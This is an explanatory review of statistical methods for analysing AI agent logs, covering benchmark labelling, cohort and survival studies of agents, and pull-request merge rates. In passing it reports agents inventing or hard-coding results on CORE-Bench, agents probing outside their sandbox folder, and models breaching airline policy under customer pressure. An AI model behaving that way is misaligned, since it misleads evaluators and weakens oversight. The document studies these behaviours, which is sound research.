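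The labelling first revealed a fault in the team's experiment. On τ-Bench Airline, the scaffold gave agents example conversations, some of which came from the test itself. The team had to discard the results of these runs, which had cost about $1,000. The associations between behaviour and success therefore rest on the other 1,634 runs, from three benchmarks. AssistantBench questions require web browsing, SciCode problems require scientific programming, and CORE-Bench tasks require reproducing the results of research papers.

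| Benchmark | What counted as verification | Success with it | Success without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Checking key results against a second, independent source | 76.7% | 55.3% | 1.39 |
| SciCode | Writing a test and passing it | 50.2% | 26.9% | 1.87 |
| CORE-Bench | Producing the files that the task requires before writing the final report | 30.0% | 26.5% | 1.13 |

These are ratios of success rates, so a value above 1 means that agents succeeded more often when they verified their work. The three rows measure rather different things. A SciCode agent that writes a test does not count as verifying if its code fails that test, so the label partly reflects whether the code works. On CORE-Bench, an agent can get the label only if the task asks for such files.

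The definition of success also varies by benchmark. Agents solved fewer than 10% of SciCode problems, so the team counted a run as successful if it solved any part of a problem. On AssistantBench, a run needed a score of 0.75 to count as successful. The team left out of the comparison runs in which the agent declined to answer, including any in which it had checked its result and found the evidence too weak.

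Some rubrics nearly restate the outcome. The AssistantBench rubric for environmental obstacles applies only if the agent gave no final answer. GPT-5 flagged 56.4% of failed runs and 2.3% of successful ones, a ratio of 24.5, but a run without an answer can hardly succeed. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a preprint that uses 28 rubrics, has a similar problem with its "unchecked deliverables" label, which applies if the agent did not check its work against the task, but also if part of the work is missing.

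### What the manual check covered

To test the labels, Kapoor and colleagues read samples of flagged runs and measured precision, the share in which a person agreed that the behaviour was present.

| Benchmark and rubric | Flagged runs checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, instructions | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench, verification | 31 | 100% |
| τ-Bench Airline, instructions | 36 | 94% |

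Even with 31 correct labels out of 31, the true precision could be as low as 89%. More importantly, the only verification rubric checked was the one for CORE-Bench, where the association with success was weakest. Claude Sonnet 4 also applied one AssistantBench rubric. Its agreement with GPT-5, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

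"Holistic Agent Leaderboard" did not check unflagged runs, because confirming that a behaviour is absent requires reading an entire long log. How often GPT-5 missed a behaviour is therefore unknown. The paper also did not check the CORE-Bench rubric for flagging final reports with the wrong field names or data types. GPT-5 flagged 28.1% of successful runs under this rubric, so either many of those labels are wrong or the grader accepts reports that violate the rubric.

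### How much verification helps

Kirgis (2025) summarised the main finding in a conference talk, *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, saying that agents are nearly twice as likely to succeed when they can verify a solution. The talk gives no exact figure. In the table above, only SciCode comes close to a doubling, and the table controls only for the benchmark. Stronger models may verify more often, and some questions are easier both to answer and to check.

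The team also fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the benchmark, the task, the model, the number of messages and the other labels. The odds ratio for verification was 1.87, with a 95% interval of 1.39 to 2.53. This is probably the source of "nearly twice as likely", but it corresponds to a smaller increase in the probability of success. At that odds ratio, the success rate on SciCode would rise from 26.9% without verification to about 41% with it, which is 1.5 times as high. On AssistantBench, the rate would rise from 55.3% to about 70%, or 1.3 times as high.

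Most models attempted each task only once, so the regression can adjust for a model's general ability and a task's general difficulty, but not for one model being unusually good at one task. It also can't adjust for how well a run was going before any checking. An agent that never finds an answer has nothing to verify, so verification may be a sign of progress as well as a cause of success, which would make the estimated effect of verification too high. Adjusting for recovery from errors may make it too low, because checking helps partly by revealing errors to fix.

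In coding, agents that spent more of their steps on tests also tended to solve more tasks, but that comparison has similar problems. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot show whether correcting a failure would have led to success. To find out, they would have had to save each run's state at the point of failure, correct the error and continue from there, which they could not afford.

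### Four principles and τ-Bench Airline

In their position paper, Kirgis and colleagues draw four principles from this experience. The first is to decide what the labels are for. Analysts looking for a rare event, such as a deleted database, should worry mostly about missed cases, because a person can quickly dismiss a few false alarms. Analysts linking a behaviour to an outcome have to control both kinds of error. The second principle is to confirm that the logs contain everything the labeller needs. For example, a labeller has to see an agent's instructions to judge whether it cheated.

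The third principle is to narrow a broad question into precise conditions by reading logs, then have people check the labels on both flagged and unflagged runs that were not used to develop the rubric. The fourth is to compare failed and successful runs, as described earlier, before calculating a risk ratio and adjusting it for the task and the model. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment, even after this adjustment.

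Their case study of τ-Bench Airline mostly applies the first three principles. They began looking for faulty tasks among those that almost every agent failed and those that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then judged whether each failure was the agent's fault, and the researchers reviewed every task by hand. They found nine tasks whose answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with errors in the database or the grading. Researchers at Amazon had reviewed the same 50 tasks separately.

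| Reviewer | Flagged among the 25 tasks judged faulty | Flagged among the 25 judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 |
| Amazon researchers | 20 | 4 |

The models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones, so manual review was essential. The reference labels are also uncertain, because the two human teams disagreed on nine tasks.

The averages given earlier imply that agents had a 1.6% chance of succeeding in all five attempts on the faulty tasks. Many of these tasks really were impossible to pass by following the rules. But the rubric covers only failed runs, so it can remove tasks that agents fail unfairly but not tasks they pass unfairly. The average for the remaining tasks could therefore be too high.

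The case study compares how often different models gave in to persistent customers on 13 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo did so about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar success rates. The outcome in this comparison is a breach of policy that would cost a real airline money, rather than a failed task. The case study does not calculate a risk ratio between a behaviour and failure, and this comparison is the closest it comes to one.

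### Refusals in 6,390 cybersecurity runs

A second example is a 2025 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) of its own safety tests. Nine unnamed models each made ten attempts at 71 tasks that required breaking into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The institute wanted to find out whether the models failed because they lacked skill.

For one model, B4, about 30% of runs revealed nothing about its hacking ability because nearly every message was a refusal to help. A simple count was enough to spot the problem. B4 had used the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to submit refusals. The scaffold treated each refusal as a wrong answer and prompted it to continue. Without this check, an analyst might have concluded that repeated guessing leads to failure.

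Run length would also have been misleading. Most runs with fewer than 100 messages succeeded, because a correct answer ended the run, while a failing agent could continue until it had used 2.5 million tokens.

UK AISI also used GPT-4.1 to look for less obvious signs that a model had stopped trying, such as statements that the task was impossible. On ten unsolved tasks, three models made such statements, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. The institute could not tell whether the models would have solved more tasks without these problems. Its shorter summary, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, mentions one agent that refused in 10% of its attempts but leaves out B4's 30%.

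### How labelling errors change a risk ratio

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1,000 of 2,000 runs. It is associated with failure only in the first of the two cases below. The ratios are again ratios of failure rates.

| Labels | Failure rate with the behaviour | Failure rate without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, correct labels | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 2.0 |
| Case 1, equal errors | 340 of 900 (38%) | 260 of 1,100 (24%) | 1.6 |
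| Case 2, correct labels | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1.0 |
| Case 2, errors that depend on the outcome | 330 of 890 (37%) | 270 of 1,110 (24%) | 1.5 |

In case 1, the labeller detects 80% of the runs with the behaviour and wrongly flags 10% of the others, whether or not the run failed. Each labelled group then contains some runs that belong in the other, so their failure rates become more alike and the risk ratio moves closer to 1. Equal error rates usually have this effect, although chance can move the result in either direction in a small sample. In a regression with several labels, errors in one label can also distort the estimate for another. For example, if the label for environmental obstacles is unreliable, the regression only partly adjusts for obstacles, and the estimate for verification may be too high or too low.

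In case 2, the labeller can see the outcome and looks harder for mistakes when a run has failed. Among failed runs, it detects the behaviour in 90% of those that contain it and wrongly flags 20% of those that don't. Among successful runs, these rates are 70% and 10%. The behaviour is unrelated to failure, but the labels produce a risk ratio of 1.5. Labelling more runs in the same way would only make this false result look more certain.

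### Hiding outcomes and correcting errors

The first remedy is to hide the grade and the correct answer from the labeller. Kirgis and colleagues write that their judges did not receive the result, yet the first step of their published rubric is to check whether the run failed. This check does little harm when the aim is to find faulty tasks, but it would bias a study of which behaviours are associated with failure.

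Removing the grade may not hide the outcome from the labeller, because a log often ends with an error or with the agent giving up. The analyst can cut the log off before that point. UK AISI had its labeller read one message at a time because this gave more reliable labels than reading whole logs. This also prevents the labeller from seeing how the run ended, but some behaviours, such as checking an earlier result, can't be recognised from a single message.

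The second remedy is to check random samples of flagged and unflagged runs, drawn separately from failures and successes. In case 2, the unflagged runs would show that the labeller missed the behaviour in 11% of the unflagged failures and 25% of the unflagged successes. Precision alone would not reveal this problem, because 85% of the flags are correct, about the same as in the AssistantBench check. This remedy matters most for rubrics like those in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, where the labeller marks a behaviour as absent unless it finds specific evidence. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) includes such validation in a longer procedure, in which analysts design and test the labeller in repeated rounds.

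The samples also provide the error rates needed for a third remedy, which is to correct the counts. If a labeller flags a share *q* of runs, detects a share *s* of the runs with the behaviour and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the true share is

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In case 1, the labeller flags 340 of the 600 failed runs, or 56.7%. The corrected share is (0.567 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.667, or 400 runs, which is the correct count. The same correction gives 600 for the successful runs, which restores the risk ratio of 2. In case 2, the analyst has to use separate error rates for failures and successes.

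The correction's accuracy depends on the estimated error rates. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks, or 70%, with *s* at 92% and *f* at 48%. The formula must give 50% here because the rates come from the same tasks. But *f* was estimated from only 25 sound tasks, and could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 69%. If GPT-5 flagged 70% of the tasks in a new benchmark, the corrected share could then be anywhere from 4% to 66%. With a range that wide, an analyst should improve the rubric or check more runs by hand.

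### Errors in the outcome

Graders make mistakes as well. Suppose again that runs fail 40% of the time with a behaviour and 20% without it. If the grader wrongly passes a quarter of the failures in both groups, the recorded failure rates are 30% and 15%, and the risk ratio is still 2. If it instead wrongly fails a quarter of the successes in both groups, the recorded failure rates are 55% and 40%, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. For ratios of success rates, which the Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses, wrongly failing successes leaves the ratio unchanged, while wrongly passing failures brings it closer to 1.

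Wrongful failures can be common. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, another benchmark for agents, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, overly strict limits on numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's measured performance by 17%.

Agents also sometimes pass by luck. Kapoor and colleagues found eight AssistantBench runs in which the agent came across the correct answer online, although not every agent used it. On CORE-Bench, some agents guessed results or wrote plausible values into the code instead of reproducing the research.

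Grading errors distort the results more when they depend on the behaviour being studied. In the nine airline tasks whose answer key conflicts with the policy, an agent that correctly refuses a request fails the task, so following the policy would look like a cause of failure. Inventing values would appear to help agents succeed on CORE-Bench if the grader accepted them. To prevent this, analysts can repair or remove faulty tasks and count successes obtained through shortcuts as failures. They also need to regrade samples of both passes and failures, chosen without regard to the behaviour. They can't calculate a risk ratio if they know the outcomes only of runs that a labeller has flagged.

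Even a correct grade may not show how severe a failure was. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. A behaviour that makes agents decline more often but leak less often could therefore look harmful in an analysis of task failure, even though it protects customers.

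## Cohort studies of AI agents

When an agent keeps notes from one job to the next, what it did in earlier jobs may affect what it does later. In their preprint *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) propose following such agents the way epidemiologists follow people. In a cohort study, researchers record what the members of a defined group do and then track who has the outcome, whereas in a case-control study they start from the outcomes and look back. Jiang and Colditz ran two cohort studies. In one they counted how often agents looked around outside their assigned folder, and in the other they counted wrong answers in data analysis.

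### Agents in place of people

The design copies the Nurses' Health Study, which enrolled American nurses in 1976. One analysis from it followed 118,539 women for eight years and compared strokes among smokers and women who had never smoked. Jiang and Colditz match its parts to those of an agent study:

| Nurses' Health Study | Cohort of agents |
|---|---|
| A woman | An agent with its own working history |
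| Her genes | The underlying language model, fixed at entry |
| Her age | The number of tasks the agent has completed |
| Smoking | A behaviour that nobody told the agent to show |
| Cigarettes per day | How often the behaviour occurs |
| A questionnaire every two years | An automatic log of every command |
| A stroke | An unwanted action or a wrong answer |

Researchers running cohort studies of AI agents measure an agent's age by the number of tasks it has done, because models work at different speeds and two agents may have done very different amounts of work after an hour. The researchers assign the tasks but not the behaviour, because an agent that opens extra files when its instructions tell it to be curious shows only that it follows instructions.

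The comparison with genes has limits. Each agent began with an empty history and a notebook that carried its notes from task to task. Two agents with the same model and set-up therefore started out identical, and could differ later only through chance in what the model wrote and the notes that resulted. This removes many of the confounders in studies of people, who have lived different lives for decades before they answer the first questionnaire, but it also makes 200 agents built on nine models much less varied than 200 people.

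### The safety cohort

The safety study enrolled 200 agents built on nine models from five developers. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The agents completed all 3,600 tasks. The instructions for each task listed the files it needed and stated that the other files in the folder were not part of it, but did not direct the agent to open or avoid those other files.

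| | Curiosity (the exposure) | Probing (the outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Opening a file in the task folder that the task does not need | Listing or opening something outside the folder, searching the system, inspecting the machine, trying something the environment blocks, or using private information found there |
| Tasks in which it occurred | 834 (23%) | 641 (18%) |
| Agents that did it at least once | 110 (55%) | 72 (36%) |

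Both names describe actions, and Jiang and Colditz do not infer intent from them. Probing is a possible warning sign of harm, but nobody was harmed. An agent that lists a neighbouring folder counts the same as one that uses private information.

Fixed rules labelled every command, and a language model separately judged every task. The two methods agreed about curiosity on 98.9% of tasks and about probing on 98.4%. A human reviewer who did not see the labels agreed with the rules on all 50 randomly chosen tasks. Unlike the samples checked for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, this one included tasks without the behaviour, although only about nine of the 50 would have contained probing.

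Probing was strongly clustered by agent. Of the 200 agents, 128 never probed, and the other 72 probed in about nine of their 18 tasks on average. If every agent had had the same 18% chance of probing in each task, only about six would have finished without probing.

### When a run starts to count as curious

An agent may open an extra file only after probing, in which case curiosity cannot have led to the probing. Jiang and Colditz therefore update the exposure at each command, placing the agent in one of three groups: curious earlier in the current task, curious only in earlier tasks, or never curious so far. These correspond to current, former and never smokers. Observation of a task ends at the first probing event, or at the end of the task if there is none.

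A simpler analysis would label a whole run as curious if the agent opened an extra file at any time before observation ended. This can give badly wrong results, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 runs each have two stages, 20% of the agents that have not yet probed do so in each stage, and curiosity has no effect on probing. In the first stage, 200 agents probe. Half of the remaining 800 then open an extra file. In the second stage, 80 of the 400 curious agents probe, and so do 80 of the other 400.

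| How the analyst counts | Probing with curiosity | Probing without curiosity | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for the whole run | 80 of 400 runs (20%) | 280 of 600 runs (47%) | 0.43 |
| A label for each stage | 80 of 400 stages (20%) | 280 of 1,400 stages (20%) | 1.0 |

When each run gets a single label, curiosity seems to prevent more than half of the probing. This is because an agent could join the curious group only if it got through the first stage without probing. Epidemiologists call such a period immortal time, because the study design means the outcome cannot occur during it. The second row removes this error by counting the first stage of every run as time without curiosity.

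*Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) explains that Nobel Prize winners will seem to live longer than colleagues who did similar work, even if the prize has no effect on health, because scientists have to live long enough to receive it. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes the same bias in a Canadian study of 22,620 patients who had left hospital after treatment for chronic lung disease. The researchers counted patients as users of an inhaled steroid if they collected a prescription within 90 days, and found 29% fewer deaths among users. But patients who died in the first week had little chance to collect a prescription, so most of them were counted as non-users.

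The groups can still differ after the exposure is updated. Yang and colleagues point out that analysts must still account for anything that changes during follow-up and affects both the exposure and the outcome. For example, an error message about a missing file might lead an agent to open other files in the folder and then to search elsewhere. How far the agent is into the task could also confound the comparison, since agents have had more chances to be curious by their thirtieth command than by their third. Jiang and Colditz adjust for the command number, the task and the model.

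### Generalised estimating equations

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) fit a regression to clustered data, such as the many rows that each agent supplies here. The analyst first guesses how strongly the rows within a cluster are correlated, and this guess is called the "working correlation". Jiang and Colditz use the simplest guess, that the rows are uncorrelated, which gives the same estimated odds ratios as ordinary logistic regression (Deen and de Rooij, 2019, *ClusterBootstrap*).

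The method then corrects the margins of error. For each agent, it adds up the differences between what the model predicted and what happened. If these differences are mostly in the same direction, they add up to a large sum instead of cancelling out, and the confidence interval widens. Suppose 20 agents each attempt 18 tasks, and ten agents fail every task while ten fail none. The failure rate is 50%. Treating the 360 tasks as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but each agent's 18 results are identical, so the data contain only 20 independent observations and the correct margin is about 22 points.

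Guessing that the rows are unrelated can avoid bias even when they are plainly related. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, report that other guesses can bias the estimate when a row's outcome also depends on the exposures in the cluster's other rows. That is likely here, since an agent's curiosity in one task may be related to its probing in another.

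The method corrects for clustering by agent but not by model. If agents built on the same model respond similarly to curiosity, the results are weak evidence of how a model outside the study would behave, even if the study enrols many agents.

### Curiosity and later probing

After adjustment, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high when the agent had been curious earlier in the task as when it had never been curious (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity would avoid 25% of probing events (5% to 38%), if curiosity causes probing.

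Epidemiologists call this share the preventable fraction. Suppose that *N* runs end badly and that a share *p* of them had the behaviour. If the behaviour multiplies the risk by *RR*, then without it only *pN*/*RR* of those *pN* bad outcomes would still have occurred. The number avoided is *pN* − *pN*/*RR*, and dividing by *N* gives

$$\text{preventable fraction} = p\left(1 - \frac{1}{RR}\right)$$

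If half of the bad outcomes follow the behaviour and the risk ratio is 2, the fraction is 0.5 × (1 − 1/2), or 25%. Of 100 bad outcomes, 50 followed the behaviour, and 25 of those would not have happened without it. Jiang and Colditz used a fuller estimate based on their regression model. To calculate the interval, they resampled the 200 agents 1,000 times, keeping each agent's tasks together.

In the formula, *p* is the share of bad outcomes that had the behaviour, not the share of all runs that had it. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) shows that a common alternative, which uses the share of the whole population with the risk factor, gives the wrong answer when there is confounding. In the paper's invented population, 45% of all people and 60% of those with the disease have high blood pressure, which raises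 the risk by half at every level of physical activity. The formula above gives the correct answer, 0.6 × (1 − 1/1.5) = 20%, while the alternative gives 18.4%.

Calculating the preventable fraction requires the causal risk ratio. In the earlier example of the agent that rereads files mostly on the hard task, 79% of failed runs contained the behaviour and the unadjusted risk ratio was 3.7. These numbers give a preventable fraction of 57%, but stopping the agent from rereading files would have prevented no failures.

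### One tendency or two

Curiosity and probing both involve looking at something the agent does not need, and they differ mainly in whether it lies inside or outside the task folder. An agent that tends to explore will do both, even if opening an extra file does not affect what it does next. Adjusting for the model accounts for this tendency only to the extent that all agents with the same model share it.

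Seaman and colleagues describe the same problem in studies of families. Heavier babies tend to have higher IQs in childhood, but this may be because richer families have both heavier babies and children who do better on tests. Comparing siblings avoids the problem because they share a family. The GEE estimate, by contrast, combines differences within clusters with differences between them, as *Comparing methods to estimate treatment effects on a continuous outcome* notes for trials in several hospitals. The correction for clustering widens the interval around that estimate without removing the confounding.

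The choice of reference group makes this more serious. An agent leaves the "never curious" group for good at its first curious act, and 90 of the 200 agents never left it. The odds ratio of 1.96 therefore depends heavily on comparing different agents. A more informative comparison would be between commands that follow curiosity in the current task and commands from agents that had been curious only in earlier tasks, because both sets come from agents that explore. If the odds of probing were equally high in both, a lasting tendency would be the better explanation. The preprint's main text gives no odds ratio for the second group.

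Comparing runs of a single agent would still leave differences between those runs. For example, a confusing task description might make the agent explore more widely from the start, first inside the folder and then outside it. An experiment that changed the behaviour at random would address differences both between agents and between runs.

The statistician Ronald Fisher made a similar argument about smoking, suggesting that some people's constitution made them prone to both smoking and lung cancer. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) recounts the reply that Jerome Cornfield and colleagues published in 1959. A hidden factor could explain the whole association between smoking and lung cancer only if its links with smoking and with cancer were each at least as strong as that association. The association was so strong that no plausible factor met this condition.

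The association between curiosity and probing is much weaker. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes the E-value, which is derived from Cornfield's argument and equals *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1)). Probing at any single command is fairly rare, so 1.96 approximates the risk ratio and gives an E-value of 3.3. A hidden tendency associated with both curiosity and probing by risk ratios of 3.3 could therefore explain the whole result. For the lower limit of 1.08, the E-value is only 1.4. A tendency of that strength is plausible, since some agents probed in half of their tasks and most never probed.

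Jiang and Colditz accept much of this. They write that the association is causal only if they controlled adequately for confounding, ordered the events correctly and measured them correctly, and that the data alone cannot test these assumptions. In their view, the two studies show what the design can estimate, "not how deployed agents behave". The sandbox gave every agent the same tools and the same kind of work, and agents with other permissions may behave differently. Jiang and Colditz plan to release the full protocols, logs and code on publication. Until then, outsiders cannot rerun the analysis.

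Even if the effect is causal, it would still be unclear how to prevent curiosity. Jiang and Colditz suggest limiting which files an agent can open. But they define probing to include trying something that the environment blocks, so an agent that tried to open a locked file in its own folder could then count as a case of probing.

### Changes over a working life

Curiosity fell from 32% of the agents' first six tasks to 19% of the other twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. Jiang and Colditz conclude that waiting for curiosity to fade would not remove the risk.

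The data can't show that age caused the decline, because every agent did the same tasks in the same order. The decline could instead have come from the tasks themselves, since later folders may have contained fewer interesting files. Giving each agent the tasks in a random order would separate the two effects.

Curiosity could cause some of the probing even though the rate of probing held steady as curiosity declined. If curiosity causes a quarter of the probing, the decline would reduce the probing rate by only about 2.5 percentage points. The odds of probing changed by a factor of 0.98 per task (0.95 to 1.01), which is compatible with a fall of that size and with no change.

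### The reliability cohort

The second study followed 106 agents, built on the same nine models, through 20 data-analysis tasks each, or 2,120 tasks in total. The behaviour studied was checking the data before deciding how to analyse them, for example by looking at whether body mass index was recorded in valid units. The outcome was task failure, defined as a wrong or missing answer. Agents checked the data on 76% of tasks and failed 631 tasks (30%).

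Jiang and Colditz predicted whether an agent would fail a task from how often it had checked in its earlier tasks, so that the checking came before the failure. After adjustment for the model and the task, the odds of failure were 0.82 times as high (0.67 to 0.98) for each additional standard deviation of checking. For example, a failure rate of 30% would become about 26%. If the association is causal, about 7% of the failures (0% to 14%) would have been avoided had every agent checked as often as the top quarter did.

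This measures a habit rather than a single act. Agents that check often may also be careful in other ways, which would produce the association even if checking itself had no effect. Checking could also help in later tasks, if an agent uses the notebook to record a fault in the data and then avoids it.

Checking fell from 83% of the first ten tasks to 68% of the last ten, while failures went from 31% to 29%. These trends are again hard to interpret because the order of the tasks was fixed. The agents may have learned enough to need less checking, or the later tasks may have been easier.

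Jiang and Colditz also compared pairs of agents with the same model on the same task. In 19% of the pairs, one agent was right and the other wrong, which they present as evidence that agents with the same model often behave differently. But if every agent had had the same 30% chance of failing every task, 42% of the pairs would have had different outcomes, so the model and the task together account for more than half of the variation in outcomes.

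### Time to the first failure

An agent that fails at once and one that fails after long good service may have the same failure rate, but they need different safeguards. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, describes when failures happen. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the chance that a run fails at a given step if it has not failed before. The chance of getting through several steps is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

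$$S(t) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t)$$

The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates this from the observed failures at each step. It can include censored runs, which stop before anyone knows whether they would have failed. Suppose that two of ten runs fail at the first step, an outage then cuts off four of the remaining eight, and one of the last four fails at the second step. The estimated chance of getting through both steps is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. Counting the four lost runs as successes would give 70%, and leaving them out would give 50%. The estimate assumes that the lost runs would have failed as often as those that continued. Jiang and Colditz do not treat completing a task as censoring, because an agent that has finished cannot fail later.

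The preprint *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applies survival analysis to 84,540 runs by eight language models. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. Taking the small reward counted as failure, although it harmed nobody, and happened in 14,025 runs (about 17%).

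The hazard was 6.2% at the first step and averaged less than 1% at each later one. The hazard can fall even if no agent becomes more patient as it waits, because impatient agents fail early and drop out. For example, if half of all runs have a 10% chance of failing at every step and the other half never fail, the overall hazard starts at 5% and falls to 2.6% after ten steps. Bogdanov and colleagues found different curves for different models. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had a low and nearly constant hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral had a second peak late in the run.

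They used logistic regression to estimate what raises the hazard, with one row for each step of each run. A run that takes the reward at step 3 has three rows, with the outcomes no, no and yes. A run that never takes it has 20 rows, all with the outcome no. The model has a separate baseline for every step, so it compares runs that have lasted equally long. The safety cohort's analysis works in much the same way, with commands instead of steps.

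| Condition | Odds ratio for taking the reward at a given step |
|---|---|
| Told to act as a child, compared with an adult | 8.65 |
| Told to act as a senior, compared with an adult | 5.60 |
| Required to question itself first, compared with allowed to | 1.10 |
| Working alone, compared with seeing other agents' choices | 0.99 (p = 0.51) |

The researchers assigned these conditions, so an agent's own tendencies cannot have determined which condition it was in. This makes the effects easier to interpret than the odds ratio for curiosity. However, they are less informative about spontaneous behaviour, since an agent told to act as a child may take the marshmallow because that fits the role.

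Bogdanov and colleagues also examined the reasoning that agents wrote just before they took the reward. Self-contradictions were more common in texts with more words such as "because" and "although", at 1.9% in the quarter of texts with the most of these words and 0.4% in the quarter with the fewest. The researchers warn developers not to treat elaborate reasoning as a sign of reliability. But all of these texts come from runs that failed, so they cannot show whether self-contradictions or these words predict failure.

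Immortal time can also affect survival analysis. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied conversations in which a model first answered a question correctly and then received up to eight messages pressing it to change its answer. The data cover nine models and 36,951 turns, and the outcome was the first wrong answer. A sudden change of subject between two messages raised the hazard, but a larger total of such changes over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt in conversations that survive several changes.

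Some of their models update the total of the changes at every turn and so compare conversations of equal length. The models that predicted best instead use one summary of the changes in each conversation. If that summary covers the conversation up to the first wrong answer, an AI that takes longer to give a wrong answer has more time to accumulate changes, and a high total would look protective even if it had no effect.

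## Agents' pull requests in public code repositories

On a benchmark, a coding agent fails if its code does not pass hidden tests. When developers use agents on real projects, the agent's work reaches the project as a pull request, a proposal to change the code, and someone with authority over the project merges it or closes it without merging. Researchers usually treat an unmerged request as a failure.

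### The AIDev dataset

Most of this research uses AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with 456,535 requests. AIDev now holds 932,791 requests, dated up to 1 August 2025, from 116,211 repositories, each containing one project's code and its history. OpenAI Codex produced 87% of the requests, and GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code produced the rest.

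Researchers mostly analyse a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. For these, AIDev also includes reviews, comments and the changed code. It does not include the steps the agent took, so the studies relate outcomes to features of the finished request, such as its size, rather than to the agent's behaviour during the run.

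AIDev identifies agents by signs such as branch names and bot accounts, which can mislead. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) audited 325 merged pull requests. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, and humans had made all the substantive changes in 6.2%.

### Features of rejected requests

In the conference paper *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) compared merged and unmerged pull requests in the curated subset. Developers had merged 24,014 of the 33,596 requests (71.5%). The table shows the paper's effect sizes converted to AUROC, with unmerged requests counted as failures.

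| Feature of the request | Cliff's delta | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failed automated checks | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Lines changed | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Files changed | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Review comments | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Lines revised during review | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Even the strongest of these signals is weak. In a logistic regression with all five features, each additional failed check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%. The coefficient for changed lines was −0.0000028, which means that about 3,600 additional lines lower the odds by about 1%, although Ehsani and colleagues write that each additional line does. The associations with comments and revisions were not significant.

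The number of failed checks may partly result from the decision whether to merge, because Ehsani and colleagues count failures at the pull request's last update. By then, developers have often fixed the failures in changes they want, but nobody has fixed those in abandoned requests.

"Unmerged" requests include those that are still open. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) counts 31,284 closed requests in the same subset, so about 2,300 of the 9,582 unmerged ones were still open.

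Ehsani and colleagues read 562 rejected requests to find out what had gone wrong. In 228, no human had meaningfully engaged with the request. Another 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed automated checks. Only 34 were rejected mainly because the implementation was incorrect or incomplete. According to the summary in *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), two similar studies also found many rejections that are weak evidence about the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes 35.7% of rejections to a clear failure by the agent. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) examined 326 unmerged bug fixes and found that the most common reasons were that tests failed or another request had already solved the problem.

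### Task, agent and repository as confounders

Merge rates also vary with the type of task. The figures below come from Ehsani and colleagues.

| Agent | All requests | Bug fixes | Documentation | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 82% | 92% | 68% |
| Cursor | 65% | 68% | 74% | 46% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 57% | 75% | 67% (3 requests) |
| Devin | 54% | 43% | 71% | 35% |
| Copilot | 43% | 42% | 61% | 27% |
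| All agents | 71% | 64% | 84% | 55% |

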